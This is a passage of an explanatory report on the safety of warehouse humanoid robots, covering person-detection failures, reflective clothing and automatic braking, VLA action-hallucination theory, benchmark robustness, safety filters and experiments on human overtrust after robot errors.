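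In *ALERT* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid avoided people who moved at up to 2 m/s with about 30% of their bodies hidden. The system's estimate of the centre of a person's body was off by 8 cm on average, and the robot's avoidance commands lagged changes in the person's movement by about 100 milliseconds. Both figures are good enough for slow work at arm's length, but an average position error leaves out anyone the system failed to detect.

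Poor light can make a detector unreliable at any confidence threshold. *AegisBench* (2026) tested person detection in aerial search-and-rescue images. Across three training runs, a detector missed 11% to 13% of people in clean images and 77% to 82% after the mildest artificial darkening. Average precision, which covers every threshold, also fell sharply, so the choice of threshold was not the cause. People appear much smaller in aerial images than they do to a robot in a warehouse aisle, where the size of the drop would probably be different.

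The effect was much smaller in a test with building-site images. In *Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures*, average precision fell from 88.2 in good light to 86.4 in poor light. That detector looked for missing helmets, vests and other protective gear, not for people. "Poor light" can evidently mean anything from a dull afternoon to near darkness, so a warehouse can make little use of a test result that doesn't include a light-meter reading.

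Movement is a further problem for robot-mounted sensors. *FRESHR-GSI* (2025) simulated a depth camera and found that estimates of a person's distance were off by an average of 11.3% from the working robot's viewpoint, against 5.1% from a separate observer's. At 2.6 m, an 11.3% error is 29 cm. Kramer and colleagues used a fixed rig, so their images have no blur from a robot's own movement, and none were recorded in dust, fog or smoke. Their scores therefore probably overstate performance on a dusty building site.

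*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) tested a sensor for a factory transport robot that projects a line of light onto the floor and detects objects by the breaks they cause in the line. The researchers placed shoes, tools, boxes and other objects about 50 cm from the robot, in ordinary laboratory lighting. The system failed to detect them in just under 5% of trials, and these failures were mostly outside the region where it detects best. A robot that detects someone at 50 cm must already be moving slowly to stop in time.

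Tests in working facilities have other limits. *Bird's-eye view safety monitoring for the construction top under the tower crane* (2025) used 376 test images from a Hong Kong building site, showing more than 10,000 workers, but its system needed 1.6 seconds to process each image. A worker walks about 2.6 m in that time, which is the entire separation distance in the worked example. *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025) used 1,800 images from an active warehouse with automated vehicles. Even if a detector made no mistakes in 1,800 independent trials, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate was below about one in 600.

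### Cars that did not brake for reflective clothing

Workers often wear reflective clothing so that drivers notice them, but it can make automatic braking systems less likely to detect them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund, tested three small SUVs from 2023 (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). Each car approached a crossing at 40 km/h at night while an adult dummy moved across its path from one side or the other. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in black with a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

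The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before impact for the Honda and the Mazda with low-beam headlights.

| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
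|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

In the clearest comparison, at 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black but did not slow when the same clothing had reflective strips. The jacket had a mixed effect, since it helped the Mazda in weaker light. Each percentage is an average of at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests. They suggest that the strips may have broken the human outline into segments that the software did not recognise as a person.

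Real safety clothing has reflective bands on bright fluorescent fabric rather than on black. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four newer cars using a pedestrian dummy dressed in this kind of clothing, a shirt and trousers that met the highest American visibility class. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the outfit did not make the cars worse at avoiding the dummy by day. At night, without street lighting, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs in ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 in safety clothing.

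That total combines very different results from individual models. When safety clothing replaced ordinary clothing, the Chevrolet Malibu's successes rose from one in five runs to three, while the Honda Accord's fell from two to none. The Accord did not brake at all for the safety clothing, though it had responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothing. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve, so AAA's result alone is weak evidence. The IIHS result for another Honda makes it more convincing. A warehouse that buys 150 robots of one model would have that model's weakness in all 150, however well other makers' robots perform on average.

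Lighting in most warehouses differs from that in these night tests. Reflective bands send light back towards its source, and a car's headlights point the same way as its camera, so the bands can look far brighter than the rest of the body. Under ceiling lights, often at 100 lux or more, they look much like ordinary grey tape. AAA's daytime results suggest that safety vests should do little harm to detection there. The danger is greater in a dark loading yard, during a lighting failure, or with a robot that carries its own lamp. Depth cameras and lidars that emit infrared light also have a light source beside the sensor, and strong reflections can disturb their readings even in a bright hall.

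Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard test dummies may encourage makers to design for a narrow range of appearances. The dummies in IIHS's ordinary tests wear black shirts and blue trousers. A humanoid's acceptance test should therefore use the clothing worn at the site and the light levels of the darkest shift.

### Comparing misses with safety targets

Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 encounters, which is far better than the per-image rates in these tests. A robot that meets ten people an hour would then miss someone once every 1,000 hours on average. That is 1,000 times the level d limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours, and 10,000 times the rate at the strictest end of the level d band. The fleet of 150 humanoids in the earlier example would miss about 900 people a year.

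To match the limit, the detector could miss only one person in ten million encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent encounters without a miss, or more than three years of work by the whole fleet. This is one reason learned detectors are hard to certify.

The comparison is imperfect because the level d limit counts only faults, not misses by working equipment. For example, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which the detection part, consisting of the button and its connections, fails dangerously about once in 1.1 billion hours. That figure excludes the times when nobody presses the button soon enough, because deciding to press it is the operator's job. When a learned detector replaces the operator's judgement, the failure rate still excludes the detector's mistakes, even though no person is now responsible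 for noticing the danger.

A missed detection may also be less serious than a hardware fault. A stuck relay can disable the stop in every encounter until someone finds it, whereas a missed detection may last a fraction of a second, and the worker may not be in the robot's path. The factor of 1,000 is therefore not a ratio of injuries, but it does show that the hardware's certified failure rate gives almost no information about how often the robot will fail to stop for someone.

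### Whether repeated images and a second sensor help

A robot relies on a series of images, not just one. If a detector misses 10% of people per image and its errors are independent, it misses the same person in five consecutive images only once in 100,000 times. At ten images a second, five images take half a second.

*Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (2026) relies on this reasoning. Its models were 93.49% accurate at checking for faulty forks on a warehouse lift, and the paper forecasts 100% accuracy once software can pool about 54 predictions for each fork. This forecast fails for any fork that the model misjudges from every angle.

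The same problem applies to detecting people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 999 encounters out of 1,000 the detector misses the worker in 10% of images, and that these misses are independent. In the remaining encounter, she is lying behind a pallet and the detector misses her in every image. With five images per encounter, the robot misses the worker in all five in only one in 100,000 ordinary encounters, but it still misses about one worker in 1,000 overall. Fifty images would barely lower that rate, because the detector would still miss the worker behind the pallet.

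The car tests suggest that such cases occur. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers the last 20 m in 1.8 seconds. In that time, a camera taking 30 images a second (an assumed rate) produces 54 images. The Honda and Mazda in the IIHS test never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, so their errors must have persisted from image to image, or at least recurred often enough to prevent braking. Jayawickrama and colleagues likewise found that tracking quality over successive scans depended mainly on the detector and hardly on which of two tracking programs they used.

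A second type of sensor should help more, since darkness that blinds a camera does not affect lidar, but this depends partly on how the software combines the two. Suppose each sensor independently misses one person in 100 and raises a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000. If either sensor can stop the robot, misses fall to one in 10,000 and false alarms almost double. If both must agree, false alarms fall to one in a million but misses rise to almost two in 100, so a maker who adds a sensor this way to reduce unnecessary stops can make the robot more dangerous.

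Two of the three cars in the IIHS test had radar as well as cameras. The Honda and the Mazda both failed to respond to the dummy's reflective strips, so at least one car with radar failed. Kidd and Spivey do not explain how the systems combined camera and radar data, so it is unclear whether the radar also missed the dummy or the software was not designed to brake on radar data alone.

Even a modest overlap between the sensors' errors removes most of the benefit of using two. For duplicated hardware, Ding and colleagues assume that 10% of dangerous failures affect both channels at once, which they call conservative. If two sensors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are fully independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. With a 10% overlap, both will miss about one person in 10,000, the rate that was 1,000 times too high for level d.

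For learned detectors, 10% may be too optimistic. Kramer and colleagues trained detectors that used lidar alone or with colour images, thermal images or both. When the training data included no people lying down, all the detectors failed on them. Their sensors measured different things, but they shared the same gap in training data. Adding a thermal camera makes a detector less dependent on light but does not make up for postures missing from the training data.

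A safety-rated scanner avoids that gap because it does not use a learned model of what people look like. Its errors come from geometry, so it complements a camera better than a second learned detector would. But both could still miss a worker lying flat on the floor. The learned detectors failed on this posture, and the scanner could too, because most of the worker's body may be below a scanning plane at shin height.

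## Theory and tests of the models that plan and act

A robot that detects every worker can still choose a movement that hits one. Soh and Lim (2026) prove in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* that a common type of VLA must in some situations produce movements that the surroundings do not allow, however much data developers train it on. The proof does not show how often this happens on a real robot. Tests measure error rates, but mostly for single robot arms at a table with nobody nearby.

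### How a VLA chooses a movement

Many VLAs choose their movements partly at random. Such a model condenses the camera images, the robot's recent history and the instruction into a context c. It then draws a list of random numbers z and converts c and z into an action, a = π(c, z). The same images can lead to different movements, so one model can learn several ways to do a job. An action can be a single joint command or a short series of commands, called a chunk.

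Soh and Lim call an action a hallucination if it would break a physical law or a constraint of the environment, for example by passing through a solid obstacle or bending a joint too far. The hallucination rate H is the probability that the model samples such an action in a given situation. A plan hallucination is a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or fails to reach the goal, so the term also covers harmless failures.

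The proofs assume that the model receives the exact state of its surroundings and that every action has a predictable result, so any hallucination must come from how the model generates actions. The proof about separate safe paths also assumes that the conversion from the random numbers z to an action is continuous, meaning that a gradual change in z changes the action gradually. This holds for diffusion and flow-matching models, which refine random noise into a movement over several steps, but not for models that pick actions from a fixed list of tokens.

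### Passing a worker on the left or the right

Suppose a worker stands in the middle of a wide aisle, and the robot has learned from demonstrations to pass on either side of her. Some random draws of z produce a path to her left and others a path to her right. If z changes gradually from one kind of draw to the other, the path must also shift gradually, and somewhere in between it runs through the worker. That path would still hit her if it shifted by a millimetre, so a whole range of draws leads to a collision, and the probability of drawing one is above zero. Soh and Lim call this the topological barrier.

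They also derive a minimum rate:

H ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ] − q

Here pᵢ is the probability of each valid way past her, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and q is a correction for extreme random draws. W is half the width of the gap between the valid paths, and L is the farthest the path can shift when z changes by one unit.

Suppose, for example, that the gap is 1 m wide and the robot passes equally often on each side. If the path shifts by at most 10 m per unit of z, at least 4% of draws produce a path through the worker (ignoring q). At 100 m per unit, the minimum falls to 0.4%.

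Favouring one side also lowers the rate. If the robot passed on the right 99 times as often as on the left, the rate would fall from 4% to about 0.3%. If it always passed on the right, the barrier would disappear, but the robot would be stuck whenever something blocked that side. Soh and Lim suggest choosing the side in a separate step before the model generates the path. The planner would then choose either left or right, with no paths in between, but it could still choose badly.

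When a robot moves in short steps, it can be hard to notice that it is heading between two safe paths instead of following one. A 5 cm step straight towards a worker three metres away harms nobody, so each small action may be valid. Soh and Lim point out that such in-between actions can still lead to a dead end. If the robot keeps heading between the left and right paths around the worker, it walks straight at the worker and then has to stop or swerve at close range.

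### Tight fits

Some tasks allow only one narrow range of movements, such as sliding a tote between two rails. Soh and Lim describe the valid actions as a thin tube of radius δ around a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space of actions. The tube's volume is proportional to δ^(d−k). In their example, seven numbers describe a grasp on the side of a mug, but a valid grasp can vary in only two ways, the angle around the mug and the height. The exponent is therefore five, so halving δ makes the volume 32 times smaller. To succeed as often as before, the model has to concentrate its actions 32 times as densely.

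A model can achieve this precision by squeezing a wide range of random draws into a small range of actions, or by mapping many separate draws to the same action. If it does neither, it misses. Overcoming this precision barrier is possible but takes extra computation. For models that refine a movement in steps, the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Touch sensors or a simple controller that guides the tote along the rail can also correct a near miss. Without such a correction, the tote jams, and a worker may reach in to free it while the robot is still pushing.

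### Long tasks

A long task gives the robot many chances to fail. If each step has at most a probability γ of keeping the goal within reach, a task of T steps succeeds with a probability of at most γ^T. Soh and Lim call this the horizon barrier. If γ is 99%, a 20-step task succeeds at most 82% of the time.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
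| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

The result does not require the errors to be independent, because γ is the best chance from any state in which the robot can still finish. A step counts as failed here only if the robot cannot recover, so dropping a tote is not a failure if the robot has time to pick it up again. A robot that noticed every failed attempt and could retry it once, with the same odds, would raise its success rate from 99% to 99.99% per step, and to 99.8% over 20 steps. Most of the failures in the table would be unfinished jobs, not injuries.

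Longer chunks reduce the number of decisions but make each one harder, because the whole chunk has to be right. They also delay the robot's response to people. If a robot carries out a half-second chunk without using new images, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 80 cm before the model can respond to her. Soh and Lim describe a common compromise in which the model predicts a long chunk but the robot carries out only the beginning before the model predicts a new one.

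### What the proofs leave open

To calculate a hallucination rate for a real robot, an engineer would need W, L and the success rate of each step. Soh and Lim ran experiments only on artificial problems, one with two-dimensional actions and one with the mug grasp, and did not use a physical robot. Hallucinations rose roughly in proportion to the number of separate safe regions, and rose sharply as the tolerance shrank. Both results agree with the theory.

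Under its assumptions, the topological barrier rules out a rate of zero but not a very low one. In the aisle example, a minimum rate of one in ten million would require a path that shifts by about four million metres per unit of z. A model whose path changes that sharply works in practice like a switch between left and right, which is the design Soh and Lim recommend. Their conclusion that scale alone is unlikely to make VLAs robust is a reasonable interpretation, but the theorems do not prove it, because they set no useful minimum rate for a model that learns a sharp enough switch.

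### Simulated tests under changed conditions

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves everyday objects, for example by putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists scores of 97% to almost 99% on it for several models. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible changes in the objects' starting positions.

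A program can score well on such a test by copying. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built one that finds the most similar moments in the recorded demonstrations and repeats their movements. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO tasks with no model trained to choose actions. A score above 90% is therefore weak evidence that a robot could cope with a situation missing from its demonstrations, such as a worker kneeling beside the shelf.

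*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models, some of them variants of one another, by changing one condition at a time. According to *DIVA* (2026), the full test has 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks, and the official procedure forbids training on the changed conditions. The table gives the success rates of four models.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
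| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera position or field of view | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |

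Much of the resistance to changes in lighting comes from a camera on the arm's wrist, because it shows the object from close up. Without that camera, OpenVLA-OFT fell to 68.2% under changed lighting and to 16.8% when the main camera moved. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) reports that changed lighting and backgrounds shifted the arm's approach sideways and in depth, so it missed its grasp or pushed an object in the wrong direction. Such a shift matters more when a worker's hand is next to the object.

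Zhou and colleagues found a much larger drop when they moved the objects. The scores of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero, while a newer model, π0.5, scored 38% on one group of tasks. Fei and colleagues' layout scores are higher partly because they combine moved targets with added clutter, which several models handled well. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, the arm still reached for where it usually stood. A warehouse robot that behaved this way could reach into a gap on a shelf where a worker has just put her hand.

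Fei and colleagues found that the models often ignored the instruction, which makes their scores for changed wording less reassuring than they look. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the models tended to fetch the original one. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with random letters, and the arm made nearly the same movement as before. A worker could not rely on such a robot to obey an instruction to put down its tote and wait.

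Newer models handle some changes better, but a buyer who looked only at an average score would miss how much results vary by type of change. The best of Fei and colleagues' ten models scored 66.4% under camera changes and 50.3% from a new starting pose. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% under camera changes, 66.0% from a new starting pose, and 98.3% under changed lighting. *ΔWAM* (2026), which tests a model that also predicts how the scene will change, reports 96.2% from new starting poses but only 60.9% under camera changes and 58.4% with a new layout. *MambaAct* (2026) reports 86.4% with a new layout and 73.5% with noisy images.

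Training can remove much of the weakness if developers know what will change. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model scored 91.1% with the usual camera and 16.8% after the camera moved. Training on pairs of images that show the same moment from different viewpoints raised the second score to 87.2%. This result is little evidence of how the model would handle changes that the training left out. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) names several that earlier tests omitted, including drifting camera calibration, different control rates and changes to the gripper, all of which could occur on a robot in daily use.

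All these scores measure task success. Zhou and colleagues formally describe an episode as successful once the objects reach the required state. A robot could therefore get a full score even if its arm swept through the space where a person would normally stand, and it would fail if it stopped because it was unsure.

### Tests on real robots

Real robots show the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. It succeeded in 8 of 25 attempts under unfamiliar conditions, such as when the carrot was near the limit of the robot's reach. It succeeded in 32 of all 50 attempts, so it must have succeeded in 24 of the other 25. Further training raised its successes under unfamiliar conditions to 17 of 25.

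*LM-X* (2026) compared three models on seven tasks and four types of robot, with 20 attempts per task. Its own model succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on average, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 in 50.7% and π0.5 in 36.4%. All three had received extra training for each task. These rates are far below the scores from simulation, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested robots on longer tasks with objects that were not in their training. Its model scored 82.5%, against 47.5% for a version without the additional pretraining. The weaker model often froze when a cube started in a place that the training data covered poorly. Freezing counts as a failure, but it is probably safer for a nearby worker than reaching for a missing object, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' simulation.

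Most tests of this kind are small. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes typical evaluations as narrow and often limited to fewer than 15 attempts. Even if a robot succeeded in 15 out of 15 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. People have to reset the scene and watch the robot for each attempt, so larger tests take a lot of staff time. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) needed more than 20 hours for about 800 attempts with seven models. *RoboColosseum* (2026) is attempting larger-scale testing, with more than 100 robots in five countries and full-time staff to operate them.

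### From table-top arms to humanoids

Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026) warn in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* that performance in simulation often correlates poorly with performance in the real world, because simulators simplify lighting, surfaces and joint stiffness. They add that most real-world tests use WidowX or Franka robot arms in a fixed setting. Scores from these tests are poor estimates of a humanoid's error rate.

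The types of failure seen in fixed arms probably carry over to humanoids better than the failure rates do. A fixed arm usually has a fixed main camera, whereas a humanoid's viewpoint changes as it moves, and it arrives at the shelf in a slightly different position each time. In Fei and colleagues' tests, changes to the camera and the starting pose reduced performance most, and a walking robot encounters both in normal work. The cross-view results suggest that developers can include such variation in training, but a test on a fixed arm cannot show whether they have included enough.

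A legged humanoid also has to keep its balance while it works, and Poria and colleagues list coordinating walking with handling objects as an unsolved problem. One reason is that the model or controller has to choose many joint movements together.

*Uni-LaViRA* (2026) used the same language and vision models to guide a Unitree G1 humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with two arms. The tests revealed three types of failure that had not appeared in simulation. In one, changes in light made the software confuse the colours of the objects it was looking for. The researchers reduced this problem by fixing the camera's exposure at the start of each attempt. They treated these trials as demonstrations and did not measure success rates.

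*HITCH* (2026) used a model trained without real images to make a G1 carry a box between two tables and walk around obstacles. The robot had no finger control and held the box between its palms. In successful carrying attempts, which lasted about a minute, it spent an average of 11.5 seconds waiting for decisions from a remote server. It spent about as long taking pictures, mainly because it had to wait for its head and body to settle. A model this slow cannot respond in time to someone stepping out of an aisle, so a faster system has to protect that person.

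*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which chose actions while a much faster controller handled a humanoid's leg movements. The combined system could handle objects but had difficulty with precise contact and long tasks. Soh and Lim's precision and horizon barriers would suggest these difficulties, although their theory may not be the reason for them. In simulation, the model could often improve its chances of success by taking more steps. This was harder on real robots because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in time, so a robot next to a worker cannot rely on repeated attempts.

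### Recognising a danger and acting on it

In a test of safety reasoning, a model may judge whether the scene in a photograph is dangerous, plan a task for a simulated robot, or control the movements of a real one. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) finds that safety benchmarks have not kept up with the models' capabilities.

A model that answers correctly about a photograph may still move unsafely. Poria and colleagues note that the reasoning ability of language models transfers poorly to the VLAs built from them, even on simple jobs such as picking up an object or operating a drawer. As an invented example, suppose a model recognises 95% of the situations in which it should not swing a tote, and its movements follow that judgement 80% of the time. Its judgement then prevents the swing in only 76% of those situations (0.95 × 0.80). The experiments with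 missing and meaningless instructions give a reason to doubt that a model's movements always follow its words.

The score also depends on the definition of an unsafe action. A test that counts only contact would pass a robot that swings a tote 5 cm from a worker's face, while one that counts every approach within 2.6 m would fail almost any robot in a warehouse aisle. A useful test must also include safe tasks that the robot should complete, because a robot that refused every task would take no unsafe actions.

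### Failure detectors and safety filters

A runtime failure detector monitors the robot during a task and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. It can use signals from the model itself. *LM-X*, for example, predicts the model's progress and uncertainty along with its movements. A safety filter replaces a dangerous action with a safer one, such as a slower movement or a stop.

The detection rate alone is a poor measure of how useful an alarm is. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of lifts, and a detector catches 90% of the failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of good lifts. In 10,000 lifts, the detector catches 90 failures and raises 495 false alarms, so about 85% of its alarms are false, and staff may start to ignore them.

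The alarm also has to come early enough. If a detector needs half a second of unusual movement before it reacts, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm in that time. Li and colleagues warn that when milliseconds count, a safety check can take so long to compute that a correct decision is useless. A detector with a half-second delay may prevent the next mistake in a long task, but it would not protect a worker within arm's reach.

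Soh and Lim analyse a related arrangement, in which a checker accepts or rejects each proposed plan before the robot moves. Suppose the planner produces a valid plan 82% of the time, as in the 20-step example, and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. With up to three attempts, the robot carries out a bad plan about 0.2% of the time and fails to act about 1% of the time. Without the checker, it would carry out a bad plan 18% of the time.

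The same checker helps much less when good plans are rare. At 95% success per step, a 135-step plan is valid about once in 1,000 attempts, and around 91% of the plans the checker accepts are bad. Soh and Lim recommend checking parts of a plan as the robot goes along and discarding groups of plans that share a flaw. For a warehouse robot, that could mean checking the route before the lift and the aisle again before the turn.

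These calculations assume that the checker catches 99% of bad plans of every kind. This assumption fails if the checker relies on the same picture of the scene as the planner. If the robot's detector misses a worker in an aisle, both the planner and the checker treat the aisle as empty and a path through her as valid. The checker wrongly accepts close to 100% of such plans, and new attempts do not help.

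A safety filter has the same weakness. With the reaction time and braking from the earlier worked example, a robot may move at 1.0 m/s when a worker is 2.6 m away. If she is actually 2.0 m away, the safe speed is 0.70 m/s, but a filter that receives the 2.6 m estimate still permits 1.0 m/s. If the detector misses her completely, the filter does not slow the robot for her.

Invented rates make the size of the effect easy to estimate. Suppose the detector misses a worker in one encounter in 1,000, and every miss leads to a dangerous movement. Suppose also that when the detector finds the worker, the planner still chooses a dangerous movement one time in 100, and that the filter fails to catch one dangerous movement in 100 even when its information is correct.

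| Arrangement | Dangerous movements in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| No filter | 110 |
| Filter that uses the robot's own detector | 11 |
| Perfect filter that uses the robot's own detector | 10 |
| Ordinary filter with its own sensor, equally good and independent | 1.2 |

A filter that shares the robot's detector is worth having because it removes most reasoning errors. Better filter software can then prevent only one more dangerous movement in 10,000 encounters, because the other ten happen when the detector misses a worker. A separate sensor also prevents most of those ten. With the 10% overlap from the earlier two-sensor example, the figure of 1.2 would rise to about 2.2.

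## Experiments and surveys on trust after a robot's error

Safety around a robot also depends on how people behave, which depends partly on how much they trust it. Trust can affect how close a worker walks to the robot, whether she waits for it to finish a lift, and whether she reaches in to free a jammed tote. An error can make her trust the robot too little, but in several experiments, people kept relying on a robot they had just watched fail.

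### Trust, reliance and perceived safety

Researchers use "trust" to mean both an attitude and a behaviour. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025), in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, describe the attitude as a person's partly reasoned, partly emotional evaluation of the robot, and give delegating a task as an example of the behaviour. Researchers measure the attitude with questionnaires, but they have to watch what people do to measure the behaviour, which is often called reliance.

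Perceived safety is a person's judgement of whether a robot might hurt them. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, contrast it with absolute physical safety, which depends on measurable quantities such as distance and speed. A person's attitude towards a robot, reliance on it and perceived safety may not match. A worker may rate a robot as unreliable, walk past it anyway because the detour is long, and feel nervous until she is clear of it.

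Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a robot and how reliable it is. A worker who overtrusts a robot comes too close or counts on a stop that does not happen. A worker who trusts it too little avoids it, overrides it or switches it off. Too little trust can also lead to injuries, for example if workers go back to lifting heavy totes by hand or disable a sensor that protects others in the aisle. Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi observed a delivery robot in a hospital and found that nurses on one ward adjusted their routines to it, while nurses on another locked it away when they could.

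Workers cannot judge a robot's safety reliably from experience when its dangerous errors are rare. Suppose that one walk in 10,000 past a moving robot ends in an injury that keeps a worker at home for 30 eight-hour days, and that a detour takes 10 seconds (all invented figures). The average loss is then 86 seconds of working time per walk past the robot (30 × 8 × 3,600 / 10,000), so the detour is worthwhile even without counting the pain of an injury. But a worker who walks past 20 times a day has a 95% chance of getting through her first 25 days unhurt, and after those 500 safe walks the detour will probably seem pointless to her.

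### People who followed a robot after it had failed

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested people's reliance on a robot in a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the robot first guided each participant through a building. A hidden researcher controlled it, and it took some people into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot directed people to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly minutes earlier.

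The institute gives a total of 42 volunteers, probably because that number includes further tests with other failures. In one of these tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the safe route they already knew. Participants questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

Participants may have followed the robot for reasons other than overtrust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists three that the researchers considered: participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. The group that saw the robot fail to find a conference room was also small. All 13 people in it then followed the robot, but the true proportion could be as low as 79%, at 95% confidence,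 which would still be high.

In on-screen simulations without a realistic emergency, by contrast, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. In one of the group's simulated emergencies, people's stated trust correlated strongly (0.745) with their decision to use the robot. Real smoke and a physical robot may weaken that link, so online experiments could overstate how much an error changes behaviour at work.

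Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, measured both attitudes and behaviour. Participants met a home companion robot that worked either correctly or with faults and made some odd requests. Of 40 participants, 27 poured orange juice on a plant at the robot's request. The faults significantly lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but did not seem to have much influence on whether people complied.

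This experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. With 20 people in each group, a split such as 15 people complying with the correct robot and 12 with the faulty one could well be due to chance. The type of request, including whether people could undo the result, did have a significant effect on compliance. A worker may think she can undo stepping in front of a robot by stepping back, but she can do so only if she has time.

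Being in a group may also affect how people respond to a robot. Robohub, a robotics news site, describes a field test in which Serena Booth's robot asked people to let it into a student residence. People on their own admitted it in 19% of trials, and groups did in 71%. Only one of the 108 participants asked whether it had card access. The robot had made no error beforehand, so the test measures only how readily people comply with a robot. But workers are often in groups, and most experiments on robot errors test one person at a time.

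### When errors happen and which ones lower trust

*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues, extends an earlier review of what trust in robots depends on. That review collected 29 studies, of which 10 had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental effects. The average correlation between trust and the factors studied was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in trust. The average experimental effect was 0.71 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in the higher-trust group above about 76% of the other group.

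The experimental effect looks much larger than the correlation because the two are on different scales. With equal groups, an effect of 0.71 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. Both averages also combine characteristics of the robot, the person and the surroundings, so neither measures how much a single error reduces trust.

The timing of a robot's error affects how much people trust it. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, made a robot less reliable at different points in a run. The drops affected people's trust and how often and when they switched between the robot's autonomy modes. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, measured trust during the run and found that ratings collected only at the end did not show the trust lost after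 early failures. They also found that trust lagged behind changes in reliability.

Inertia matters because trust can lag behind changes in a robot's reliability. In a simple model, a worker expects a robot to succeed 95% of the time, and each encounter closes a fifth of the gap between her expectation and the robot's true success rate. If a software update cuts the true rate to 60%, she will still expect about 71% after five encounters (60 + 35 × 0.8⁵), so she overtrusts the robot during that time. After a repair, the same lag leads her to avoid a robot that has become reliable.

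Desai and colleagues also found that information about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of trust. A warning light could therefore keep workers at a distance even if their answers to a trust questionnaire stayed the same.

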